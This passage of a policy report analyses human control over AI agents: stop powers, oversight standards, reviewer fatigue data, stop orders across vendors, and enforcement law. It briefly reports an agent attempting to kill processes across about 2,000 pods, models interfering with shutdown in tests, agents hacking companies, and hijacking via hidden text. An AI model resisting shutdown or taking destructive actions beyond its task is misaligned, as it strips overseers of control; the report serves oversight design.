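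Under that approach, a person has meaningful control if they have the information, time, authority and technical means to change what the agent does. Approval, oversight and responsibility are often mistaken for control. Suppose the agent proposes to send €80,000 to an account the company has never paid. A clerk who sees only the amount and clicks "yes" has approved the payment. A manager who can see the payment but cannot stop it is overseeing it. The finance director, who is on a flight with no connection, is responsible for any loss. None of them controls the payment. The clerk would if the screen also showed that the account number had changed yesterday, and if company rules let clerks hold a payment without asking anyone.

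### Four powers

People who talk about stopping an agent can mean refusing an action beforehand, interrupting it midway, withdrawing the agent's permissions, or reversing the result. How much each power is worth depends on the action:

| Power | Bank transfer | Email | Change to a power network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse beforehand | Works well if the payment can wait | Works, but slows every reply | Works for planned switching, too slow for sudden faults |
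| Interrupt midway | Works for a batch of payments, hardly ever for one instant payment | Works for a mailing to thousands, not for a single message | Works between steps, but a half-finished sequence may cut off customers |
| Withdraw permissions | Prevents the next transfer | Prevents the next message | Prevents the next command, but somebody has to take over |
| Reverse the result | Depends on the recipient's bank and often on the recipient | Impossible once somebody has read it | The operator can restore the line but can't undo the outage |

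A person can refuse an action only if software outside the model holds the request, shows them the details and waits for their answer. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For the €80,000, no answer should count as a refusal. On a power network, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, so the software might have to take a pre-set protective action instead.

For a person to be able to interrupt an agent, the agent must work in steps, with known points where it can safely stop. Suppose the company's agent is paying 200 salaries and somebody stops it after 120. Unless the software has recorded which 120 people it paid, restarting the job will pay them twice. The stop signal must also reach the program that carries out the steps without passing through the model, because hidden text could mislead the model into ignoring it.

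Withdrawing an agent's permissions requires a way to cancel its credentials at every service that accepts them, and the agent can keep acting until the cancellation takes effect. This is the broadest power, but it is crude because it also stops tasks the person may want to continue, such as paying the electricity bill.

To reverse an agent's action, the operator needs a copy of the earlier state and usually someone else's help. The operator can restore a deleted file from a backup without asking anyone, but a bank normally can't take money back from a recipient who has already withdrawn it.

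The email costs the least of the three actions but is the hardest to undo. A short delay helps a lot. If the mail server holds each of the agent's messages for ten minutes, a person can cancel any one of them without approving the rest. A delay also works for payments that aren't urgent, but not for a network fault that needs a response within a second.

### What the ITU, the EU and ISO/IEC would require

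ITU proposes to study four parts of human oversight. For the invoice agent, a standard based on them might require something like this:

- **Intervention triggers:** the agent has to ask before paying more than €10,000 to a new account.
- **Escalation criteria:** the clerk gets the request first. After 15 minutes without an answer it goes to the finance manager, and if nobody has answered by 5 pm the payment waits until Monday.
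- **Audit trail:** the record shows what was on the clerk's screen, the decision, and how many seconds the clerk took.
- **Accountability:** the clerk answers for the decision, but only in light of what the screen showed. The finance manager answers for the €10,000 threshold.

The ITU could respect the focus group's ban on AI governance by specifying the fields and leaving the amounts and names to the company. The World Bank gives governments some similar advice. It recommends plain consent screens, so that nobody can manipulate people into approving what they don't understand, and human confirmation of high-risk acts. It also recommends that people be able to suspend agents or use a kill switch, according to Biometric Update.

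EU law goes further, and Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight mandatory for all high-risk AI. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or leaves them for the organisation using it to implement. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Cutting the power to an agent halfway through a switching sequence wouldn't qualify if that left a hospital without electricity.

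Of the three test cases, Article 14 probably covers only the power network, and only where the agent helps to keep the network safe. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure but not paying invoices or sending emails. The article also sets no time limit for halting the system, and its stop provision applies to the system itself, so it does not settle what happens to helpers it has engaged at other companies.

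The duty doesn't apply yet either. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how providers can comply.

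CEN's standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, a companion to the logging draft. It divides oversight into review after the event, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. The draft sets requirements for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state. These match the powers to refuse, interrupt and reverse fairly well, but none covers withdrawing an agent's permissions. This is a gap for agents, though an understandable one in a standard for AI systems in general, since a program that only scores loan applications has few if any permissions to withdraw. The draft also covers overloaded reviewers and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One clause deals with cases where no person could intervene in real time.

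ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) covers whether a controller can observe a system's state and change it, how control passes from one party to another, and the time and other resources the transfer takes. It also describes how to test these things. Handing over control takes time, and it may be unclear who is in charge during the handover. If the network agent can't continue during a storm and passes control to an engineer who has been doing something else, the engineer needs a few minutes to work out which lines are open.

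However, this document deliberately leaves open whether the controller is a human or another external agent. An agent that another agent can stop at any moment could therefore be fully controllable with no person involved. A second document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is meant to cover the human's role.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| ITU framework for human oversight | A proposed study for the focus group |
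| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies to stand-alone high-risk systems only from 2 December 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; public comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published in April 2024 as a technical specification |
| ISO/IEC 42105, guidance for human oversight | Draft; public comments closed on 16 February 2026 |

### Forty-two reviewers

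Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which makes 40 requests a day that matter enough for a person to check. At 30 seconds a review, the work comes to

1,000 × 40 × 30 seconds = 1,200,000 seconds ≈ 333 hours

or about 42 people working eight hours without a break. Few companies would pay for that, since they bought the agents to save labour. If a filter escalates only 2% of the requests, 800 remain. They take under seven hours, so one person can manage.

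Agents also work at night and at weekends, so keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people on 40-hour contracts. Requests also come in bursts. If a fault makes 100 agents ask for help at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes for an answer from the person on duty. An attacker could cause such a burst to hide a bad request. ITU warned in its 2025 workshop report that too many requests for intervention lead to decision fatigue, rushed approvals and eventually a failure of oversight.

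The best data on this come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

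In a controlled experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions went on.

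Anthropic built the filter and had a commercial reason to show that it works. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A clerk reviewing a payment of €80,000 from an employer's account might well be more careful. Still, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for the test setting to explain easily. The fall from 17% to 5% is more useful for standards, because it suggests that each extra request makes the next review worse.

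Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

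People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. This shows that people read the plans, but not that they catch errors in them, because some rejections will be matters of taste. An agent that submits one plan for the month's supplier payments may get a better review than one that asks for approval 200 times.

When a filter chooses which requests a person reviews, what happens to those requests matters a great deal. Say 40 of the company's 40,000 daily requests are harmful, and the filter catches 89% of them, as in the experiment. About 36 reach the reviewer among the 800 escalated requests, and the other four go ahead unreviewed. If the reviewer is no better than the testers, about five of the 36 are refused and 31 go ahead. If the filter instead blocked all 800, it would stop all 36 harmful requests but also about 764 legitimate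 ones. A sensible compromise is to block the requests first and let a person release them one by one, so that an inattentive reviewer delays legitimate requests instead of letting harmful ones through.

Either way, nobody looks at the 39,200 requests that the filter lets through, so whoever sets the filter controls those requests, not the reviewer. Anthropic has since started making the filter the default for most users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

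### Passing a stop command between vendors

In the examples so far, one company has run all the agents. Suppose instead that a buyer's assistant has engaged a procurement agent at a second company, and that agent has engaged an ordering agent at a third. When the buyer presses "stop", the assistant halts at once. The other two agents run on other companies' servers and keep ordering until the stop message reaches them. Any supplier that checks their credentials offline will keep accepting those credentials until they expire.

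The ITU's proposed work on the trust control plane includes the way trust signals spread through hierarchies of agents. A stop command would be an obvious signal to start with. It could work like this:

1. The assistant's operator signs a stop order with the time, the job's trace number, and an instruction either to halt now or to finish the current step first.
2. The operator sends it to every company it gave work to. Each of them checks the signature, stops its own agent and forwards the order to any company further down the chain.
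3. Each company sends back a signed reply: stopped, already finished, or unable to stop.
4. If a reply is missing after a few seconds, the operator treats that agent as still running and asks the card issuer and the suppliers to refuse its orders.

The last step becomes important as chains grow. If an agent engages five helpers, each of them engages five more, and each of those another five, there are 155 helpers. If every message has a 99% chance of getting through, about four helpers will not receive the stop order, most of them at the far end of the chain, where the operator has no direct contact. Sending the order again will fix lost messages, but it won't help if a company's server is down or the company has never implemented the command.

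Stopping an agent immediately can do damage. The procurement agent may have cancelled an order with one supplier and not yet placed the new one with another, which leaves the buyer without a desk. Letting the agent finish its current step avoids this, but if someone has used hidden text to hijack the agent, that step may be the theft. The person pressing the button often won't know whether the agent has been hijacked, so the standard needs a default. Halting immediately seems right for payments and messages, where a pause usually does little harm. For a power network, it is more likely to be safe to finish the sequence or return to the last stable state.

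Anyone who can forge a stop command can also use it to cause harm. A ticket tout could halt a concierge company's thousand agents in the minute that popular seats go on sale, and an attacker could switch off the agent that balances a power network during a storm. Agents can misuse the command as well. In one of Anthropic's own long-running sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are units of running software. An automated filter blocked the attempt, which would have destroyed work in progress on hundreds of processors.

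The obvious protection is to limit who can stop what. The buyer could stop their own job, the operator all of its own agents, and a supplier only what happens on its own site. But strict checks could block someone who has lost their password and needs to stop an agent in an emergency. One solution is to make a temporary pause easy and a permanent stop hard. Anyone on the operator's staff could pause an agent for ten minutes, after which it would resume unless someone with more authority confirmed the order. Even this would be too permissive for the power network, where a ten-minute pause is long enough to cause a blackout.

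In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the mechanism has to work without the agent's cooperation.

### Can a standard secure meaningful control?

Anyone who believes that a standard can keep a person in control of an AI agent has to defend four claims: that a standard can turn control into requirements a tester can check, that software can pick out the decisions that need a person, that the person will judge those decisions well, and that the companies involved will carry out the person's order. If all four are true, a product that meets the standard leaves a person in meaningful control.

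The first claim holds for two of the four parts of control, time and technical means, because a laboratory can press the stop button a thousand times and measure how long the agent takes to halt. Information is harder to test, but an auditor can check whether the screen showed the changed account number. Authority is the hardest. A clerk who is shouted at for holding up 200 salaries over a false alarm won't do it again, whatever the company's rules allow. A defender of the claim could reply that auditors can look at how often people have stopped an agent and what happened to them afterwards. That would expose some bad employers, but an agent that nobody ever stops may simply work well.

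Critics of the second claim can say that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. The natural reply is to let the agent do only what a person has approved as routine and send everything else to a reviewer. This is safer, but it pushes the number of escalated requests back up towards a level that would need 42 reviewers, at least until the list of routine actions is long enough.

A deeper objection takes up one of the questions from Roff and Moyes. If a person writes the rules in January and the agent applies them in June, it isn't obvious that anyone is in control in June. ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the Red Cross committee's blog, offers a reply from the weapons debate. It argues that people should not equate meaningful control with direct human intervention. The law requires attackers to take certain precautions. In some circumstances they may meet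 that requirement by relying on an autonomous weapon, while in others they need to be closely involved. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the argument has limits even for weapons. It is convincing for shopping, because a buyer who allows one desk, at up to €300, from three named suppliers has decided nearly everything that matters. It works less well for the power network, because the engineer who wrote the rules may not have foreseen the storm.

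The evidence from programmers counts heavily against the third claim. Defenders can answer that the experiment tested a bad design, in which reviewers got many small requests and had no reason to read them, and that a standard could require fewer and larger decisions. A standard could also make the experiment a routine check by requiring operators to plant known dangerous requests among the real ones and report the share that reviewers caught. The software would discard any planted request that a reviewer approved. If the share caught fell below, say, 90%, the operator would have to reduce the load or add staff. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. This requirement would fit well in CEN's draft, which already has a clause on testing for automation bias. Reviewers may learn to spot the planted requests and relax about the others, so somebody would have to keep inventing new kinds.

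The fourth claim is false as it stands, because a voluntary standard can't make a careless vendor obey a stop order. But a person doesn't always need the vendor's cooperation to stop an agent. Whatever the vendor does, a bank can refuse the agent's next payment, and a network operator can cut off the agent's access to its switches. Stopping is therefore most dependable at the service that carries out the action. Email is again the difficult case, because an agent locked out of the company's mail server can open an account with another provider and keep writing, though no longer from the company's address.

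## Making the standards hold across vendors

If a careless vendor ignores stop orders, a regulator, a big customer or a court can sometimes make it follow the standard. The usual word for this, "enforcement", covers four different jobs, and an organisation that can do one often can't do the others.

### Adopting, proving, detecting and punishing

A standard might require every agent to halt within ten seconds of a signed stop order. A vendor adopts the rule by building the stop command into its product. Someone then has to prove that the product conforms, for instance with timed laboratory trials. Detecting a breach means discovering, for example, that an agent in real use kept buying for a minute after its customer pressed "stop". The vendor's punishment could then be a fine, damages or lost business.

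Only vendors and operators can adopt the rule. A vendor can test its own product and declare that it conforms, though a test by a customer or an independent laboratory would be more convincing. Breaches show up mostly at the services where agents act and in operators' logs. Regulators and courts can punish breaches, and so can any company the vendor can't do without.

The ITU can write the rule and publish a method for testing compliance, but it cannot by itself prove that a product conforms, or detect or punish a breach. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalties are.

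A weakness in identity, permission, records or human control can undermine the other three. If a vendor saves €200,000 a year by leaving out the stop command, and a regulator catches one such vendor in 50 each year, the fine has to exceed €10 million to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. If the regulator caught twice as many, the fine would only have to exceed €5 million.

### Five routes from voluntary to binding

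| Route | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in law | Vendors and operators within the law's scope, sometimes including foreign ones | Uses the law doesn't list, and vendors with nothing in the country to seize |
| Public procurement and development lending | Vendors that want government contracts | Agents that only private customers use |
| Gatekeepers such as browsers, app stores and payment networks | Anyone who needs the gatekeeper to reach customers | Agents that can go around it |
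| Contracts and insurance | Companies whose customers or insurers can insist | Individuals running free software, and uninsured operators |
| Liability | Vendors and operators that a victim can identify and afford to sue | Small losses, untraceable agents and companies without money |

A law can refer to a standard without requiring it. The EU AI Act does this with harmonised standards, which the EU has requested and cited in its Official Journal. A company may comply some other way, but then it loses the presumption of compliance and has to show that it complies.

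US guidance has become binding more gradually. The standards institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Within 18 months, it had appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement requirements, according to The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The article predicts that NIST's work on agents will be adopted in the same way, and that plaintiffs' lawyers will cite it as evidence of what a careful company would do. This is only one favourable precedent, and many voluntary standards are never written into laws or procurement rules.

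Buyers can push vendors to adopt a standard without any government involvement. By early 2026, they were increasingly asking vendors to support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, because they didn't want to depend on one supplier. But buyers ask for what they need themselves, and a company gains directly from an agent that works with its calendar but much less from one that keeps good records for people outside the company.

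Card networks show how a gatekeeper can enforce a standard through contracts. Shops that take cards agree with their payment processors to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. The networks could require signed purchase limits for agents in the same way. That requirement wouldn't affect agents that only send email or fill in forms, because they don't need a card.

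Contracts can also pass a requirement down a chain of suppliers. A company could require the operator of its assistant to use only procurement agents that obey stop orders, and the operator could require the same of its own suppliers. Insurers could charge less for agents that meet a standard, but they need years of claims data to set the discount, and commercial agents are too new to have produced it.

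Liability works best for large, traceable harm, because few people would sue over a small loss such as a €290 desk. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so a buyer whose agent paid the wrong shop would have to rely on contract law or national rules.

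### How browser makers police certificate issuers

X.509 is an ITU standard, but the ITU does not decide which certificate issuers browsers accept. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each keep their own list of accepted issuers. An issuer removed from a list can still sign certificates, but visitors to its customers' websites get a full-page warning, so the customers leave.

In 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created hundreds of false certificates, including one used to spy on Google users in Iran. DigiNotar had passed its audits, and it kept quiet about the break-in for weeks. Within days of the discovery of the false Google certificate, browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted issuers, and it was bankrupt before the end of September. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates for its own websites,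 had to find replacements quickly.

Later removals did less damage to bystanders. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large issuer that had repeatedly broken the industry's rules. The change took effect that November, and certificates issued before then kept working until they expired. Chrome applied the same treatment to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary from August 2025.

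For web certificates, someone does each of the four jobs. Websites and issuers adopt the format, auditors check the issuers, public logs of certificates let anyone spot a false one, and browser makers punish issuers that break the rules. The DigiNotar case suggests that the auditors are the weakest part of the system, and that it works because the browser makers don't depend on them.

This would be hard to copy for agents. Almost everyone reaches the web through one of a few browsers, but an agent can call a shop's ordering service directly, without going through a program that all shops have in common. Anyone can also find a false certificate in the log, whereas only the buyer and the supplier may know that an agent ordered the wrong desk. Browser makers, or companies like them, could still police the issuers of agents' certificates in much the same way. That would keep careless issuers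 out, but it wouldn't show how the agents behave.

A gatekeeper that also sells agents has a reason to be stricter with its rivals' agents than with its own. Google, for example, makes a browser and sells agents. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, though a small vendor could go out of business before winning its appeal.

### What happened when the US required caller authentication

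STIR/SHAKEN is a scheme that lets phone companies check whether a caller may use the number shown on the screen. It uses X.509 certificates too:

1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number, and gives the call a grade from A to C.
2. It signs the grade, the two numbers and the time, and sends the signature along with the call.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and decides whether to connect, label or block the call.

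Congress passed a law requiring the scheme in December 2019. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made large phone companies use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, and gave smaller companies more time. Older networks can't carry the signature, so the FCC exempted them. A call that crosses one of these networks arrives unsigned, even if the caller's and recipient's phone companies both follow the rules.

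The gap turned out to be large. In 2024, fewer than half of calls still had a signature when they reached the last phone company, according to TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software. The scheme also didn't solve the problem of unwanted calls. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024. Those totals include wanted calls, such as dentist reminders, and might have been higher without the scheme.

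Some of the unwanted calls had valid signatures because the callers had rented real numbers. A signature helps investigators trace a call by showing which company vouched for it, but a caller who can be identified can still make nuisance calls.

The FCC does have a strong penalty, which is to remove a phone company from the database where phone companies must register. Other phone companies are then barred from accepting calls directly from it. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies.

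A regulator can impose that penalty only if it knows who the phone companies are. Agent vendors usually don't have to register, and an agent's operator may be one person with a laptop, so a regulator would first have to create a list of them. But companies can update most agent software in days, while replacing old telephone switches takes years. A missing signature is therefore more likely to be deliberate in an agent's request than in a phone call, and a shop can more reasonably refuse the request.

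### Why partial adoption protects little

The telephone figures follow a pattern that would also affect agents. Suppose a stop order works only if the assistant's operator, the procurement agent's operator, the supplier and the payment company have all implemented it. If 60% of companies comply, and each one's decision is independent of the others', the share of chains in which it works is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

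or 13%.

| Companies that comply | Four-party chains covered |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 97.4% | 90% |

This also weakens the incentive to adopt. If 60% of the other companies have implemented the stop order, a company that joins them gets a working safeguard in only 0.6³, or about 22%, of its chains. It pays the full cost at once but gets most of the benefit only when nearly everyone else has joined. Voluntary adoption could easily stall before then, which is a good argument for a law or a gatekeeper that gets many companies to adopt together.

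Companies don't decide independently whether to comply. Careful companies tend to deal with one another, and if the 60% that comply traded only among themselves, 60% of chains would be covered. Even that average is too optimistic for fraud, because a fraudster can look for a procurement company that ignores stop orders and use it every time.

It is better, where possible, to design safeguards that any one party can apply alone. If all four companies could refuse orders from an agent that its operator has reported as hijacked, at least one of them would do so in

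1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

or 97% of chains, at the same 60% rate of compliance. The price is more wrong refusals. If each of four complying companies mistakenly blocks 1% of honest orders, independently, together they block almost 4%.

### The OSIA demonstration

Products built to the same standard may still not work together. A conformity test compares one product with the text of the standard. An interoperability test connects products from several vendors and checks whether they complete the whole task. Two products can each pass a conformity test but fail an interoperability test if, for example, the standard makes the time zone field optional and one product omits it while the other needs it.

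OSIA, which the ITU published as Recommendation X.1281, defines the connections between the parts of a government identity system, such as a population register and a card printer. Secure Identity Alliance's *Register a Birth, Live* (2026) announced a public demonstration at a Paris trade fair from 1 to 3 December 2026. Six competing companies (DIGITECH, iDAKTO, IN Groupe, Mühlbauer, Thales and X Infotech) were to register the birth of a fictional child, played by a visitor:

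1. The system obtains and checks the parent's identity.
2. The visitor gives some details and has a photograph taken.
3. After checking the data, the system registers the birth and assigns an identification number.
4. It prints a birth certificate with a portrait and a QR code.
5. The visitor shows the code to a phone app, which collects the data and portrait from the different companies' systems and verifies the visitor's identity.

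The companies planned to change the line-up every day. This is the most useful part of the design, because a fixed line-up could work through months of private adjustments between neighbouring companies. Swapping companies overnight is much harder without a shared interface. No account of the results had appeared by 5 December.

Even a perfect run would leave a lot unproved. Three days allow three line-ups, whereas a process with five steps and three vendors to choose from at each has 243 possible line-ups. The companies volunteered and knew the script. The announcement mentions no impostor, lost connection or software update halfway through. No demonstration can settle whether an office in another country would accept the certificate, because that is a legal question. The organisers also have an interest in success, since Debora Comparin chairs the OSIA Initiative, works for Thales and co-chairs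 the ITU's focus group on agents.

A test for agents should include failures. Six vendors could run a furniture order in which the buyer withdraws permission after the third step, a product page contains hidden instructions, one vendor changes its model overnight and another goes offline. They would also have to repeat each run many times, because an agent that succeeds once may take different steps the next time.

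### The law in the EU, the US and China

The EU AI Act is the most detailed law that a standard for agents could connect to. It covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. After this year's amendment, the timetable looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
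|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
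| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the exemption for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The high-risk requirements include the rules on logging and human oversight, which matter most for agents. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to late standards and delays in setting up conformity assessment in member states. The European Commission had wanted the requirements to start only once it had confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The requirements will therefore apply even if the standards are late again.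 If the European standards on logging and oversight come out in mid-2027 as planned, companies will have roughly half a year to apply them.

Fixed dates seem better because companies sit on the committees that write the standards. Under the Commission's plan, companies that disliked the law could have delayed it by slowing that work.

Whether an agent falls under the high-risk rules depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and scoring credit as examples, so the rules would probably cover a recruitment agent. Who supervises the agent depends partly on who built the model. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's AI Office now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A start-up that builds its agent on another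 company's model will usually answer to a national authority instead. A chain of four agents could therefore have several supervisors, each seeing only part of it.

The amended Act covers some relations between vendors. Providers of high-risk systems need written agreements with the suppliers of their models, tools and components, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, and if regulators catch one offender in 50, its expected fine is at most €1,200. Lower fines for small companies are reasonable in general, but a fault at the smallest company in a chain of agents can make the whole chain fail.

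The US has less binding law. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began on 17 February 2026, aims at voluntary guidelines, open-source protocols and research on security and identity. There is also a voluntary federal process for the most capable models under an executive order. California has binding duties for developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) defends three state laws on such models, citing agents that hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. But laws about frontier developers usually don't cover a company that runs a procurement agent on somebody else's model.

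The US government can still act abruptly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A company can apply such an order only as precisely as its identity checks allow, which is a practical reason to have identity standards in place before the next emergency.

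China has gone furthest on standards for agents. It has issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact, according to The Next Web. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, but regulators or state buyers can require even a recommended one. A foreign vendor may then have to support a Chinese identity format as well as any the ITU or the IETF produces, unless someone builds a way to translate between them.

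### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these routes work only if someone can find the vendor and the vendor still controls its product. An open-weight model breaks that assumption, because anyone can download its parameters and run it at home. The developer can't recall the copies or apply a new rule to them. It might ship the model with agent software that carries out stop orders, but a user can remove that software in an afternoon.

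Regulators can still reach the original developer, companies that sell services based on the model and firms that rent out computing power, but they will mostly miss a fraudster who runs the model on their own hardware. The remaining place for checks is the services where the agent tries to act, so it makes sense for standards to set requirements for the request and for whoever runs the agent rather than rely on promises about the model. Honest people who run their own agents will need a cheap way to meet those requirements.

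### Agents that pass as people

A shop can't apply a rule for agents to an agent that looks like a human customer. Amazon had this problem with Perplexity's browser. The EU's duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't solve it, because the duty applies only when an AI interacts with a person. An agent would have to be recognisable as an AI when it chats with a shop assistant, but not when it only clicks through a checkout page.

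A ban on agents posing as human would restrain only vendors with a reputation to protect. Incentives may work better. Shops could give identified agents faster service and accept their returns without argument, and card networks could make operators pay for disputed purchases that they didn't declare as made by an agent. Hiding an agent would then be expensive, but it would still be worthwhile for ticket touts, because shops would refuse their orders if the agents identified themselves.

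### Certificates that describe an older agent

For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed an outside check. Self-assessment is cheap and quick, the provider knows its system better than an outside assessor could, and a provider that lies risks a fine. But the person who signs the assessment usually works for the company that needs to ship the product, which creates a conflict of interest.

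The provider also makes the first decision about whether the rules apply. A system that controls part of a power network counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amending law lets the provider define that purpose, and excludes systems meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance. A vendor could therefore try to avoid the rules by describing its network agent as an efficiency tool. Draft Commission guidelines would stop the most blatant attempts, because a disclaimer in the terms of use wouldn't count if the marketing promoted high-risk uses, but the Commission had not adopted the final text by 20 November.

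Even an accurate certificate can go out of date quickly. If a laboratory needs eight weeks to assess an agent and the vendor updates it every week, the certificate describes a version that is eight updates old when the laboratory issues it. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch early and call every later change minor. It might also delay a safety improvement to keep the exemption.

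In a November paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a risk rating should cover the model as the company will deploy it, and should be revisited after updates or safeguard failures. For agents, a workable version might have three levels of retesting. A change to on-screen wording would need no new test, a change to a tool or permission would trigger automatic tests the same day, and a new model would suspend the certificate until a laboratory had repeated the main trials.

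### Tests that stop at the border

A German supplier may receive an order from an agent that only a laboratory in Singapore has tested. If Germany doesn't recognise the result, the agent's vendor has to pay for another test, and it could need 20 tests for 20 countries with separate rules. If each pair of those countries signed its own recognition agreement, they would need 190 agreements, so a single arrangement that all of them join is more practical.

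Under the Common Criteria arrangement, member countries already accept one another's security certificates for IT products, though generally only at the lower levels of assurance. They still want their own experts to examine the most sensitive products. Testing for agents will probably be divided the same way, with shared tests for agents that shop and national tests for those used in power networks.

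Recognition requires tests that are comparable, evaluators that other countries believe, and some way to withdraw recognition from a laboratory that passes everything. Three proposals from the autumn of 2026 deal with parts of this:

| | Standards | Verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents | Mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and perhaps an international institution to enable verification | Statement by 22 leaders at launch, not binding |
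| Singapore's UN framework convention, 26 September | An institution that could do for AI what the ITU does for telecommunications | A function like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), starting with comparable test methods | Idea put to the UN General Assembly |
| UK's Manchester Compact, 30 November | New international standards from the UK's AI Security Institute, for discussion | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Planned for signature at a G20 summit in November 2027 |

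*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore" a new institution. The call doesn't create a testing regime or set the capability thresholds at which the institution would convene states, as *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes. The US and China, where most of the leading developers are, did not sign it.

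Singapore's proposal most carefully separates writing a standard from checking compliance. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named the ITU as a model for the first job and the IAEA for the second. A framework convention, like the one on climate change, would set out principles and institutions first and leave details for later, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Balakrishnan accepted that countries don't trust each other and suggested starting with scientific work on testing and quick reporting of incidents across borders, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported. That order seems sensible because a country can check a shared test method itself before it has to trust anyone's results.

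The comparison with the IAEA is weaker than it looks because IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, while anyone can copy a model in minutes and change an agent between inspections. Inspectors with access to a developer's computers could check much more than outsiders can, but they still couldn't check the copies of an open-weight model.

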